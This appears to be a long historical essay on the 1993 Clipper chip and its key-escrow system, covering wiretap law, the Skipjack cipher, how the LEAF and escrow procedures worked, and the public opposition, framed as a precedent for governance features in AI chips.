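# The Clipper chip and key escrow as a precedent for mandatory governance features in AI chips

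## Encryption, wiretapping and the origins of the 1993 proposal

The Clipper chip was a microchip for encrypting telephone calls that the US government proposed on 16 April 1993. It offered strong encryption, but two government bodies would each keep half of a copy of the chip's secret key. Officials with legal authority to tap a line could collect both halves and listen. Cryptographers call this arrangement key escrow. Few people bought the chip, researchers found flaws in its design, and the government abandoned the scheme before the end of the decade. Legislators and researchers have since proposed rules that would give someone other than the owner some oversight or control of AI chips. The chips might report their location, meter their use, or stop working without continued authorization. How relevant Clipper's failure is to these proposals depends on whether it failed for reasons that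 would apply to any chip with built-in access or control for an outside authority, or for reasons specific to telephones, encryption and the early 1990s.

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data center, that does the arithmetic for training or running a large AI model. The largest models need many thousands of these chips, so controlling the chips gives some control over who can build such models. Clipper's only use to its owner was to scramble and unscramble calls, but, like mandatory governance features in AI chips, it would have given a third party some power over hardware that somebody else had bought.

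### Ciphers, keys and secure telephones

A cipher is a fixed procedure that uses a key, which is a string of bits, to make a message unreadable and later recover it. If the cipher is sound, an eavesdropper without the key can do no better than try every possible key. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each added bit doubles the search. The US standard at the time used a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, used an 80-bit key, which makes the search 2^24, or nearly 17 million, times longer. In *Clipper Encryption*, a 1993 briefing for the White House, FBI Director William Sessions named this added strength as one of the chip's attractions.

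Two telephones that encrypt a call must use the same key, and they normally establish a new one, called the session key, for each call. In the 1970s, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, building on an idea from Ralph Merkle, found a way to do this over a line that somebody may be tapping. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent et al., 1994) describes the steps. Both phones start with the same base number b and large prime p. The first phone generates a secret number A and sends b^A mod p, the remainder when b^A is divided by p. The second generates a secret number B and sends b^B mod p. Each phone then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, mod p, and both get b^(AB) mod p, which serves as the key.

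For example, with b = 2 and p = 11, secrets of 3 and 4 produce the messages 8 and 5, and both phones compute the same key, 4. An eavesdropper sees b, p and both messages, but has to work backwards from 8 or 5 to a secret exponent to find the key, which is easy with numbers this small. Landau and colleagues estimated that with a prime of about 1,000 bits, the phones would need some 2,000 multiplications, while the fastest method then known for recovering an exponent would take more than 2^100 operations.

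This kind of public-key exchange does not verify who is at the other end, so an interceptor could sit in the middle and agree on a separate key with each party. Secure telephones of the period therefore displayed a short checksum of the key, which the callers read aloud to each other. Computers cannot recognize each other by voice, so they need digital signatures instead. The sender transforms a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that sender and has not been altered. Governments have had far less trouble with signatures than with ciphers because signatures do not hide the message.

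A tamper-resistant chip is built to make it hard for someone holding it to read out its secrets or change what it does. Clipper depended heavily on tamper resistance because the government planned to keep Skipjack secret and release it only inside tamper-resistant hardware, so that it could control Skipjack's distribution and make it harder to study or imitate.

### What a wiretap order allowed

American police had tapped lines since the nineteenth century, on uncertain legal ground. The modern rules date from 1968, when Congress passed Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act. It allows a judge to order a wiretap if there is probable cause to believe that a person is committing or about to commit a listed crime, that the tap will pick up conversations about the crime, and that the line is connected to it. The judge must also find that normal methods of investigation have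 failed, appear unlikely to work, or are too dangerous. An order lasts at most thirty days unless a court extends it, and the telephone company must help carry it out at the government's expense. A separate statute, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), covers wiretaps for intelligence purposes, which a special court approves.

Wiretap orders were few. Landau and colleagues put the average at about nine hundred federal and state orders a year since 1968, plus slightly over five hundred a year under FISA since 1979. Installing and monitoring one tap cost $57,256 on average in 1993. But the FBI considered wiretaps very useful, and reported that its own taps formed part of the evidence behind 7,324 convictions and almost $300 million in fines between 1985 and 1991. Landau and colleagues point out that nobody can know in every case what produced a conviction, or what a jury would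 have done without the recording. Still, the figures help explain why prosecutors of organized crime and official corruption, which outsiders rarely witness, would fight to keep wiretapping.

A wiretap captures whatever signal is on the line. If the callers have encrypted it with a strong cipher, investigators with a valid court order will get a recording they cannot understand.

### The Data Encryption Standard and the division of labor

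Until the 1970s this was hardly a domestic problem, because governments controlled strong ciphers. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) controlled them. It makes codes for the military and diplomats and breaks those of other countries. This changed after the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian government agency that later became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked the public for a cipher to protect computer data. It did so in May 1973 and again in August 1974, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress. IBM supplied a design, and the NSA evaluated it and recommended changes, including a shorter key.

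The Bureau published the design for comment in 1975. Critics complained that the 56-bit key was too short and wondered whether the NSA had planted a trapdoor. The design became NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* (DES, 1977), which was binding only on federal agencies but spread to banks, computer makers and secure telephones around the world. Landau and colleagues wrote in 1994 that, until recently, no attack short of trying every key had threatened it.

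The success of DES was a setback for the codebreakers. Its full publication gave foreign users a decent cipher and a generation of outside cryptographers a design to practice on. Landau and colleagues, whose panel included the NSA official in charge of the agency's technical support for key escrow, wrote that the intelligence community might in hindsight consider the disclosure a serious mistake. By 1993 DES was also aging, as faster and cheaper computers made it more feasible to try every possible key. The country needed a successor, but the people best able to design one did not want to publish another good cipher.

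In 1984 President Reagan made a structure managed by the Defense Department, which included the NSA, responsible for safeguarding "sensitive but unclassified" information. Companies and civil liberties groups objected to military control of civilian data, and Congress responded by passing the Computer Security Act of 1987. The Act made the standards bureau responsible for setting security standards for civilian federal computers and left the NSA to give technical advice.

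In practice, the roles of NIST and the NSA overlapped almost at once. The two agencies signed a memorandum under which a joint working group would review technical security methods before NIST made them public, to check that they were consistent with national security. Critics thought this returned to the NSA the authority Congress had just taken from it. They found support in the Digital Signature Standard, which NIST proposed in 1991 using an algorithm the NSA had designed, without holding a public competition. In *Communications Privacy* (1993), Congress's auditor, the GAO, reached the milder finding that NIST and the NSA had developed federal cryptographic policy without seeking input from the businesses and academics it affected. So when the government offered the public a new cipher, formally sponsored by NIST but designed by the NSA, much of the audience already distrusted the arrangement.

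### Digital telephony as the first step

At first, the FBI worried about whether it could intercept calls at all. On an analog network, an agent could tap one suspect's line. Digital switching mixed thousands of conversations together, and call forwarding and cellular phones made it harder to link a suspect to a single line. In 1992 the Bureau drafted a bill that would have required telephone companies and operators of private office exchanges to ensure that new equipment did not block lawful wiretaps. AT&T, Microsoft, Sun and other companies opposed it, and no member of Congress would sponsor it.

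Declassified papers show that senior officials treated this bill and encryption as two stages of one plan. *Bush administration DT/Clipper strategy* (Gillogly, 1996) transcribes a memorandum from Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, to the secretary of defense, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence. President George H. W. Bush had approved the plan on 15 January 1992. The Justice Department would seek the telephony law immediately, and all parties would prepare to "follow through on the encryption problem in about a year." Scowcroft wrote that success with the telephony law would give them "a beachhead we can exploit for the encryption fix."

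The evidence of an urgent problem was weaker than the rhetoric suggested. FBI officials told the *Washington Post* in April 1992 that they had not yet botched a criminal investigation for lack of a wiretap. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaigning group that sued for the FBI's files, reported in *New Docs Reveal NSA Involvement in Digital Telephony Proposal* (1993) that the FBI had pressed on even after its field offices found no cases of hampered surveillance. The FBI replied that investigators often had not sought orders they knew would fail. FBI director Louis Freeh told Congress in March 1994 that an informal survey had found 91 recent orders that police could not fully carry out. The causes that Landau and colleagues list from that survey are cellular systems and calling features, not encryption.

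In *Encryption*, Sessions (1993) sent the White House a paper by a working group from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department. The group conceded that encryption of voice calls had so far been "somewhat limited" but predicted a marked increase as telephones went digital and wireless. The forecast was reasonable, and an agency that waits until criminals have the technology is too late to influence its design. But the public had no way of checking the forecast, because the government released these papers only later, under the Freedom of Information Act, with whole pages blacked out.

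### AT&T's telephone encryptor

In 1992 AT&T announced a commercial product, the TSD-3600, that turned a plan for "about a year" into a deadline. It was a small box that plugged in between the handset and the base of an ordinary telephone. It digitized the caller's voice, agreed on a session key with the box at the other end using Diffie-Hellman, and encrypted the call with DES. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) reports that it launched at $1,295 and was intended for business executives. Voice scramblers had been on sale for years, but Landau and colleagues describe the TSD-3600 as the first mass-market one from a major corporation. The same part of AT&T built the government's own secure telephone, the STU-III, which cost agencies about twice as much.

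Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalled that the NSA hurriedly drew up the escrow system once the government learned of AT&T's device. Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, though not on the device, and calls the account a personal recollection. The Scowcroft memorandum of January 1992 suggests a slightly different order of events, since it referred to developing "encryption access options". The AT&T device probably did not give officials the idea of built-in access, but it did force them to quickly produce a working version, as a chip that could replace a DES chip in a telephone.

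Bush had just lost the election to Bill Clinton. In the FBI's *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600 During Phase II* (1992), dated 23 December, the official J. R. Davis urged Sessions to try one last time to get Scowcroft's approval to ask AT&T to put Clipper into its second production run, due in February. Davis also warned that if word of an "exploitable" chip got out before the new administration had approved the whole plan, Clinton's people might disavow it to avoid the controversy.

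AT&T agreed to the change, and the government offered it a financial incentive. Sessions's February briefing describes a planned purchase of 9,000 units at roughly $1,000 each, paid for from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. The government also had leverage through export controls, which are rules that make foreign sales depend on official permission. US law classed encryption equipment as a munition, so a company could sell it freely at home but needed a State Department license to send it abroad. According to Blaze, the government made clear to manufacturers that it would not license a product it could not break.

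### The government's case

Clinton signed a directive on 15 April 1993, and the White House announced the Clipper chip the next day. The reasoning behind it was more careful than its opponents tended to acknowledge. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that administration officials later said they had seen three options. They could do nothing, in which case strong encryption would gradually make the wiretap statute ineffective. They could promote weak encryption, which would leave banks, hospitals and private citizens exposed to thieves and foreign spies. Or they could promote strong encryption with the keys held in escrow. Few people on any side wanted weak encryption, and officials who believed in wiretaps could not accept doing nothing.

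They also thought that most buyers would be satisfied if the government offered a good cipher cheaply and bought the first several thousand units itself. Demand for products without escrow would then shrink, and the government would not have to ban them.

In *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the package of documents that accompanied the announcement, the White House stressed that the chip gave police "no new authorities" to listen to anyone. This was legally correct, since an agent would still need the same court order on the same grounds. The new element was asking people to leave a key with the government in advance, whereas until then the government had used its warrants to take what it could find. Whether one sees Clipper as preserving an old power or creating a new one depends mostly on whether the power to intercept a call includes a guarantee of understanding it. Title III had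 not settled that question because it was written for a network that carried unencrypted speech.

The directive also ordered officials not to conceal the access from the public. Clipper was therefore a declared backdoor, which counts in the administration's favor, given how much of the preparation had been secret.

The announcement promised a voluntary scheme, but it was unclear whether the scheme would stay voluntary. The working-group paper that Sessions had sent over in February observed that adding encryption to software cost publishers almost nothing, and that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product contained them. It concluded that legislation mandating government-approved encryption "is required." Gilmore (1993), in *Some FOIA results re Clipper*, reported another mention of compulsory use among papers released that June. These documents show that the agencies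 wanted a mandate, which the President had neither adopted nor ruled out. The White House's question-and-answer sheet raised the possibility of legal restrictions on stronger encryption, called it "a fundamental policy question," and left it to a later review. The sheet added that the administration was not proposing to prohibit encryption outright, but was also not saying that every American had a right to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product."

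## How the Clipper chip and its escrow system worked

### A voluntary standard backed by federal purchasing

The White House announced the scheme on 16 April 1993 without a new law. President Clinton told the attorney general to set up the escrow system and to ask makers of communications equipment to install the chip. He told the secretary of commerce to write a federal standard for the chip. According to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), equipment makers would buy the chips from the contractor that programmed them, not from the government.

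NIST published the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), also called the EES or FIPS 185, on 9 February 1994. It covered unclassified voice, fax and computer data sent over the telephone system. NIST described its use as "totally voluntary," even for federal departments, in the notice that brought the standard into force, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

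In practice, the EES mainly affected purchasing. DES remained a federal standard, so without the EES, a department that wanted escrowed encryption would have had to formally waive DES first. The new standard let it list key escrow as a requirement when it bought equipment. NIST expected departments to adopt the chip gradually as they replaced old devices. It estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

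Products with escrow also had an export advantage, because they could go to most foreign users after an initial review, according to *Key Escrowing Today*, a September 1994 article by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the system for the government, and Smid managed the escrow program at NIST. Their article describes the system in detail, but they were not neutral about it, and they state that they did not assess how well its safeguards would work.

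### What officials wrote about making it compulsory

In April 1993 the White House left open the possibility of legal limits on other encryption, but by July the administration had decided not to propose any. It explained why in a set of answers circulated by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. It said other measures might be enough to make key escrow the easiest protection to obtain, so it would be "imprudent" to take "the far more drastic step of regulating private encryption." This argument would no longer hold if the voluntary measures failed. Assistant Attorney General Jo Ann Harris was firmer in May 1994, when she told a Senate subcommittee that the administration had "absolutely no intention of mandating private use of a particular kind of cryptography."

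The agencies behind the chip had taken a different view in private. The working-group paper that the FBI sent to the White House in February 1993 had already called for a mandate. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 1995), a research group, obtained FBI files under the Freedom of Information Act, including an undated FBI report that reached the same conclusion. The Bureau wanted legislation to ensure "real-time decryption by law enforcement" and to prohibit cryptography "that cannot meet the Government standard." EPIC's lawyer, David Sobel, concluded that the NSA and the FBI had always recognized that key escrow would eventually have to be compulsory. The papers support his account of the agencies' thinking, but they do not show that the President agreed. Because the FBI report is undated, it is also unclear whether the Bureau still hoped for a ban after July 1993.

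Defense Department papers that Gilmore and Lee Tien obtained differ on whether officials wanted to make cryptography with a trapdoor mandatory. On 30 April 1993 Ray Pollari, an acting deputy assistant secretary of defense, wrote that law enforcement and national security officials were proposing that such cryptography be "made available and required." A summary for the deputy secretary of defense three days later repeats much of Pollari's text, but in it the officials propose only that the cryptography be "made available to the public." Pollari also doubted that the government could still keep good encryption from spreading overseas. "Actually, it is too late," he wrote, since anyone with a modem could download DES software. In one trial it had taken three minutes and fourteen seconds to find a copy on the internet.

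### The chip and the Skipjack cipher

Mykotronx designed the Clipper chip, also called the MYK-78, and programmed it in Torrance, California. VLSI Technology manufactured it. A blank chip initially cost $16 and a programmed one $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. AT&T soldered a version of the chip into the TSD-3600-E, the revised model of its telephone encryptor and the only finished product that used the chip. The chip could process up to 21 million bits per second, far more than the 4,800 that AT&T's device needed for digitized speech.

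The two telephone devices agreed on a session key by Diffie-Hellman exchange, as in AT&T's original design, and each device then passed the key to its own Clipper chip. The chip encrypted and decrypted the call with Skipjack. It also produced the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, a 128-bit block from which officials could recover the session key. A larger chip called Capstone did the same for computer data and added its own key exchange and digital signatures.

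Skipjack encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, using an 80-bit key and 32 rounds of scrambling. It belongs to a family of ciphers that the NSA developed around 1980 to protect classified information. The agency began designing Skipjack in 1987, and NIST's standard refers to a classified specification dated 21 May 1991. The cipher therefore existed before AT&T announced its encryptor in 1992. If the NSA drew up the escrow system in a hurry, as Blaze recalled, it presumably rushed the arrangements for access, not the cipher.

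The government kept Skipjack secret mainly to protect its own access. If a manufacturer had learned the cipher, the family key that all Clipper chips shared, and how to make a LEAF, it could have built a telephone that worked with genuine Clipper telephones and encrypted calls with the full strength of Skipjack, but sent a LEAF that was useless to the police. Denning and Smid worried less about people who used a different cipher, since they could talk only to others who used the same one. The NSA published Skipjack only in June 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper.

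Because anyone could buy a chip containing the secrets, the standard required hardware "highly resistant to reverse engineering." It also required the chip to retain its identifier and keys without power and to accept them only once, after manufacture, so neither the owner nor the government could later give it a new unit key.

### Programming a chip and splitting its key

A blank MYK-78 needed three values before it could be used: a 32-bit identifier (its serial number), an 80-bit unit key unique to that chip, and the 80-bit family key. The escrow agents had to share custody of the unit key so that neither could use it alone.

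They did this with an operation called exclusive-or, or XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives 0 wherever the bits match and 1 wherever they differ. Here is the procedure for a key of four bits:

| Value | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unit key | 1011 |
| First component, chosen at random | 0110 |
| Second component, the XOR of the two rows above | 1101 |

Applying XOR to the two components, 0110 and 1101, gives back 1011. An agent who has only 0110 knows nothing about the unit key, because each of the sixteen possible keys goes with exactly one possible second component, and all sixteen are equally likely. For example, a second component of 0110 would make the key 0000, and 0111 would make it 0001. The same is true for an agent who has only 1101.

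Splitting the 80-bit unit key into two 40-bit halves would have been much less safe, because someone who held one half would have had only 2^40 possibilities left to try, or about a trillion, far fewer than the 2^56 keys of DES. Instead, each component was 80 bits long, the same length as the unit key. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) stated publicly that having one component made decryption no more feasible than having neither.

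Denning and Smid describe an elaborate ceremony for creating the keys, held in a secure room of the kind the government uses for intelligence material. At least one officer from each escrow agent had to be there. If one needed to step out, everybody left and the officers double-locked the door. The officers brought random numbers generated at their own offices and also typed in arbitrary characters. A workstation combined these inputs to produce unit keys and components. A second machine wrote the unit keys, identifiers and family key into the chips, at about 120 chips an hour.

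The workstation encrypted the components before copying them onto floppy disks. It made the encryption key from numbers both agents supplied, so neither agent could read even its own component without the other's help. The officers carried the disks back in tamper-detecting packages and put copies in two safes, each of which took two people to open.

The ceremony did not quite match the standard, which required that each component "be independently generated and stored by an escrow agent." A single workstation generated both components and the complete unit key. The officers afterwards ran a program to erase the key data and locked the hard disks in a safe. But for a time every unit key existed in full on one computer, so someone who had secretly altered that computer could have collected keys without involving the escrow agents. Denning and Smid list precautions against this, such as wiping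 the machine before first use and installing only factory-sealed software.

### Building the LEAF

Each chip made a LEAF at the start of a call, and the telephone device sent it down the line ahead of the conversation. The chip began with the 80-bit session key and encrypted it under its own unit key, which produced another 80 bits. It then added its 32-bit identifier, because officials who intercepted the call would need to know which unit key to ask for. The last part was a 16-bit checksum, a short value computed from other data to reveal errors or tampering. Finally, the chip encrypted all 128 bits under the family key:

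LEAF = E_family( E_unit(session key), identifier, checksum )

80 bits + 32 bits + 16 bits = 128 bits

Here E_unit and E_family stand for encryption under the unit key and the family key. The outer layer hid the identifier from eavesdroppers without the family key, who could otherwise have recognized a telephone each time it made an encrypted call. The inner layer protected the session key even from someone who had the family key. Officials therefore needed the family key to identify the chip and the unit key to decrypt the call.

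The designers also had to stop people from leaving out the LEAF, so a Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a LEAF that it accepted as valid. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the encrypted session key inside the LEAF was genuine. It verified a checksum instead. Blaze experimented with a Capstone card and found that this checksum depended on the current session key and on the initialization vector, a starting value that the sender transmits with the encrypted data. A LEAF left over from an earlier session key failed the check, and so did a LEAF with any single bit changed. Enforcement of escrow therefore depended on a 16-bit checksum, which Blaze showed in 1994 was too short.

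### A wiretapped call, step by step

Suppose police are investigating a smuggler who uses an AT&T encryptor. They first get a wiretap order from a judge and take it to the telephone company. The company normally sends a copy of the smuggler's calls over a leased line to a monitoring facility.

The agent there hears noise, suspects encryption, and passes the signal through a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board that will not start without a physical key. To set up the machine, the two officials who look after the family key have each brought half of it on a floppy disk. The processor recognizes the Clipper signal, extracts the LEAF from each end of the call, uses the family key to remove the outer layer of encryption, and displays the identifiers of both chips. Investigators can therefore tell which two devices are communicating before they ask the escrow agents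 for anything.

The police would then send a written request to the two escrow agents. On 4 February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno had named NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division to this role. The Justice Department said it chose them because they could safeguard sensitive information and respond quickly. In April 1993 the White House had promised "two independent entities." The agents belonged to different departments, but both were part of the executive branch, as were the federal investigators who would request keys.

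The procedures that Reno published that day required the request to:

- identify the agency and the people responsible for the investigation
- certify that they were conducting a lawful wiretap, and give its legal source and duration
- give the identifier of the chip
- give the serial number of the decrypt processor

A government lawyer also had to confirm that the wiretap was authorized. In a federal criminal case this was a lawyer from the US attorney's office supervising the investigation. In an intelligence case it was a lawyer from the Justice Department, and in a state case the chief prosecutor submitted the request. The escrow agents did not see the evidence or reconsider the judge's decision. The procedures required them to release the components if the paperwork was in order.

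At each escrow agent, two officers open the safe, copy the encrypted component for that chip onto a new disk, and take the disk to the monitoring facility, along with the number needed to decrypt the component. The officers check that the decrypt processor's serial number matches the request, then load their disks. The processor decrypts the two components and combines them by XOR to get the smuggler's unit key. It uses the unit key to recover the session key from the LEAF, and the session key to decrypt the call. Separate equipment turns the result back into speech.

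Both directions of a call use the same session key, so the police can decrypt both sides of the conversation with only the smuggler's unit key. They can also decrypt calls recorded since the wiretap began and follow later calls almost as they happen. Denning and Smid wrote that a planned automated version should let an agent start decrypting within two hours of a valid request.

None of this would help if the smuggler had encrypted the message with other software before it reached the Clipper chip. In answers to the Senate, NIST acknowledged that officials could not detect such double encryption from the signal alone. They would discover it only after removing the Clipper layer and finding more ciphertext underneath.

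### What happened when a warrant expired

The unit key never changed, so anyone who kept it could decrypt every recorded call the chip had made and every call it made afterwards. It was therefore important to take the key away from the police when their authority ran out.

In the system that began operating in May 1994, escrow officers typed the wiretap's expiration date into the decrypt processor, but a law enforcement officer had to give the command to delete the key. Each escrow agent then received an authenticated confirmation that the key had been deleted. If no confirmation arrived within a set period after the warrant expired, the agents would report this to the Justice Department, which would investigate. An officer who left the key in place could keep decrypting for a while but would probably be caught. Automatic deletion was planned for a later version.

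This was weaker than some people following the scheme had reason to expect. According to *KEY ESCROW PROCEDURES* (1993), a mailing-list summary, draft procedures from September 1993 promised that the components would work only in one decrypt processor and only for the duration of the wiretap. That wording suggests that the hardware would enforce both limits. In the system that Denning and Smid describe, however, the escrow officers enforced the first limit by comparing serial numbers, and the police enforced the second by deleting the key.

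The same draft stated that the procedures did not create "any substantive rights for individuals intercepted." This did not remove any protection that the wiretap laws already gave, so the summary goes too far in describing it as a revocation of people's rights to privacy and due process. But the sentence does suggest that someone whose key the agents had improperly released could not have sued over a breach of the procedures alone.

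These arrangements had no real test in the system's first year. Programming of Mykotronx's chips began in September 1993, but law enforcement had no decrypt processor for the first eight months and received a single prototype in May 1994. When Denning and Smid wrote their article, the escrow agents had not yet released a key component for an actual investigation.

### The outside review of Skipjack

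Cryptographers normally gain confidence in a cipher by publishing it and letting others try to break it. This was impossible for Skipjack, so the government offered to let a few outside experts study it in secret and report their conclusions. NIST invited eleven, and six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif.

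Brickell, Denning and colleagues published their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* on 28 July 1993, after two three-day meetings and some individual work in between. Skipjack's designer explained every feature to them, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of people, many working for at least a year, had tried to break it. The reviewers also ran their own tests on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA, checking whether the output looked random and whether it was correlated with the key or the original data. They found no weak keys, and no symmetry like the one in DES that halves the work of trying every key. They also examined differential cryptanalysis, which compares how small changes in the input affect the output, and concluded that it would be no faster than trying every key.

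The first of the report's three conclusions is that trying every key would be too expensive for decades. One Cray processor would take more than 400 billion years. The reviewers also imagined a machine with 1.2 billion chips at a dollar each, which might take one year. Their main estimate compared Skipjack with DES, whose key is 24 bits shorter. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, Skipjack would become as cheap to break after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, in 2029, as DES already was in 1993. How reassuring that is depends on how safe one thought DES was at the time. The reviewers considered DES a reasonable benchmark because nobody had demonstrated a way to break it.

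The second conclusion is that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut that avoided trying every key. The third is that the cipher would remain strong even if its design became public. The reviewers still agreed with keeping the design secret, to prevent devices without working escrow and to avoid revealing the NSA's design techniques.

Brickell and colleagues acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on reviewing the NSA's own process and relied on its staff to help program and run the tests. One of the reviewers, Maher, was working on the use of the chip in AT&T's telephone device at the time. Their findings were useful evidence from competent people, but outsiders still had to trust the reviewers and, to some extent, the NSA.

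The reviewers had also looked at other parts of the system, including the chip's resistance to reverse engineering, because a strong cipher is little use if somebody can steal the keys. But the government was still designing the escrow system, so they left their judgment of the whole system to a final report. Their published conclusions covered only Skipjack, not the LEAF, the chip's tamper resistance or the security of the escrowed keys. The attorney general did not name the escrow agents until six months later.

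## Public opposition and official adoption, 1993–1994

NIST published the draft standard for comment on 30 July 1993, two days after the outside reviewers reported on Skipjack. The Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board, a Commerce Department panel, had already held several days of hearings that spring. On 4 June, according to a timeline by EPIC, the board issued two resolutions criticizing Clipper.

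### The comments NIST received

Comments on the standard were due by 28 September. CPSR (1993) and the EFF both urged their followers to write in, and the EFF collected e-mails, printed them and delivered them to NIST. EFF (1993) also filed its own comments "in strong opposition" to the standard. NIST received 320 responses, from 22 government organizations, 22 industry organizations and 276 individuals. The EFF had forwarded 225 of the 298 responses from outside government.

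NIST reported that "nearly all" of the comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard. It did not publish a count of those in favor. The signers of a letter to President Clinton, which CPSR (1994) organized the following January, put the number at "less than a handful." NIST did count how many people raised each objection, and it answered most of them:

| Objection | Industry organizations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) | NIST's reply |
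|---|---|---|---|
| The government had not named the escrow agents or given other details of the escrow system | 19 | 213 | These were matters for the attorney general, outside the standard |
| Skipjack was secret | 15 | 193 | Secrecy stopped people from building devices without escrow |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 | Officials could decrypt only what they could lawfully intercept |
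| It was too early, because the government had not settled its encryption policy | 8 | 181 | The standard permitted escrow but did not require it |
| The government might later ban other encryption | 5 | 200 | Use was voluntary, and the administration would not propose a ban |
| US companies would lose sales abroad | 8 | 28 | Companies could still make other products |
| Criminals would not use it | 1 | 20 | The government would encourage widespread use |

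In *Re: Campaign and Petition Against Clipper*, a message to an internet forum on computer risks, Denning (1994), one of the Skipjack reviewers, wrote that a few hundred people were "hardly overwhelming in a population of 250 million." She added that most of the letters were the same and followed a circulated sample. She was largely right about the individuals, since over 80 percent of the responses from outside government repeated points the EFF had made. But a letter campaign does not explain why 19 of the 22 industry organizations and seven federal organizations complained about the missing escrow details.

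Individuals and companies also worried about different things. Nearly three-quarters of the individuals feared a later ban, compared with fewer than a quarter of the industry organizations. Companies were more than three times as likely as individuals to mention lost sales abroad.

### Civil liberties groups: abuse and a later mandate

One of the two main fears of CPSR and the EFF was that officials would misuse the keys. Marc Rotenberg, who directed CPSR's Washington office, compared Clipper to leaving the police a master key to every house on the block. His exchange with Denning appeared in the PRIVACY Forum (1994), an e-mail digest that also reprinted an article she wrote for the newspaper *Newsday*.

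Denning replied that the chip would make illegal wiretaps harder. Most telephone calls had no encryption, so anyone who could reach the line could listen. With Clipper, an eavesdropper would also need a key component from each of two agencies. Denning thought this made it "virtually impossible for anyone, even corrupt government officials, to spy illegally."

That is a good answer to the danger of a dishonest police officer but a weaker one to the danger of dishonest leaders. The second danger concerned Ronald Rivest, an MIT cryptographer and a co-inventor of the RSA public-key system. He pointed out that the whole escrow system sat inside the executive branch, so a corrupt president could order its misuse. He wrote to Denning that she might trust the officials she had met, but that this was no reason to trust their successors. The attorney general had issued the rules for releasing keys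 and could change them without asking Congress.

Although Vice President Al Gore supported the chip, he said on 11 February 1994, a week after the government adopted the standard, that the arrangement for two government agencies to hold the keys was inadequate (Levin, 1994, *Vice President Says Clipper Chip Controls Inadequate*). By June an interagency group was looking for escrow agents outside the cabinet departments.

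Critics also feared that a voluntary chip would become compulsory. The January letter argued that competing products were unlikely to survive the government's influence as a buyer, even without a ban. Denning answered that the standard was voluntary "even for the government." NIST (1994) attributed many of the comments to "misunderstanding or skepticism" about the promise that the standard would be voluntary.

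The FBI's private papers later confirmed that the skepticism was reasonable. Rotenberg's evidence at the time was weaker. He cited a draft FBI bill with fines of up to $10,000 a day and said it would mandate "a Clipper-like scheme." The bill's stated purpose was to make telephone companies and equipment makers help with authorized wiretaps, which is different from requiring key escrow. Denning's position also changed. In October 1995, in a reply to letters in *Technology Review*, she proposed a licensing program for encryption products, arguing that otherwise products without government access would flood the American market.

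### Cryptographers: a cipher they could not test

More than three dozen cryptographers, security specialists and privacy advocates, including Diffie, Hellman, Merkle and Rivest, signed the January letter. They objected that critical parts of the plan were classified and "thus beyond public review."

Denning replied that all five reviewers had found Skipjack very strong, and that "nothing can be concluded" from the doubts of anyone, however expert, who had not seen it. She also trusted Skipjack's designers at the NSA, whose ciphers protected the country's most sensitive secrets, and she did not think private information needed better protection than that.

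Skipjack's critics complained that they had no way to look for weaknesses in it, though Denning was right that they had no evidence of any. A bank that used Skipjack would have to rely on the NSA and five reviewers, whereas DES had withstood almost two decades of attacks by people with no stake in the result. Even if Skipjack was excellent, some customers, especially foreign ones, would reasonably want more assurance than that.

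Rotenberg added that in 1989 the Commerce Department had originally planned to replace DES with an unclassified public cipher that would run in either hardware or software. The department ended up instead with a classified cipher that worked only in tamper-resistant chips. NIST defended the secrecy as essential to escrow.

When a commenter doubted the chip's protection against reverse engineering, NIST estimated that it would hold for one to four years against specialized laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million. A foreign government or a large company could easily afford that.

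### Companies: customers, suppliers and software

Jim Burger, a lobbyist for Apple, told *Time* magazine that industry was "unanimous" against the chip. Apple was one of two dozen companies and trade groups opposing it, according to *Who Should Keep the Keys?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994). They opposed it mainly because they expected foreign customers to refuse to buy equipment to which the US government held the keys.

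Companies also disliked depending on a single approved supplier. Three commenters told NIST that this gave the supplier an unfair advantage. NIST answered that other manufacturers could enter the market if they met its technical and security requirements. These requirements were hard to meet. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee in June 1994, NIST (1994) reported that only one other firm had shown it could do the work, and that it might begin production by early 1996. Until then, a telephone maker that adopted Clipper would have had no other source if the chips were late or expensive.

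Four industry organizations and seven individuals asked for software instead of a chip. Software would have been cheaper and more useful, but NIST replied that it was also easy to change, which made it difficult to devise secure key escrow in software. A user could remove the part that sent the LEAF. NIST set up a working group with industry to look for a solution and expected the research to take at least two or three years.

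### Would criminals use it?

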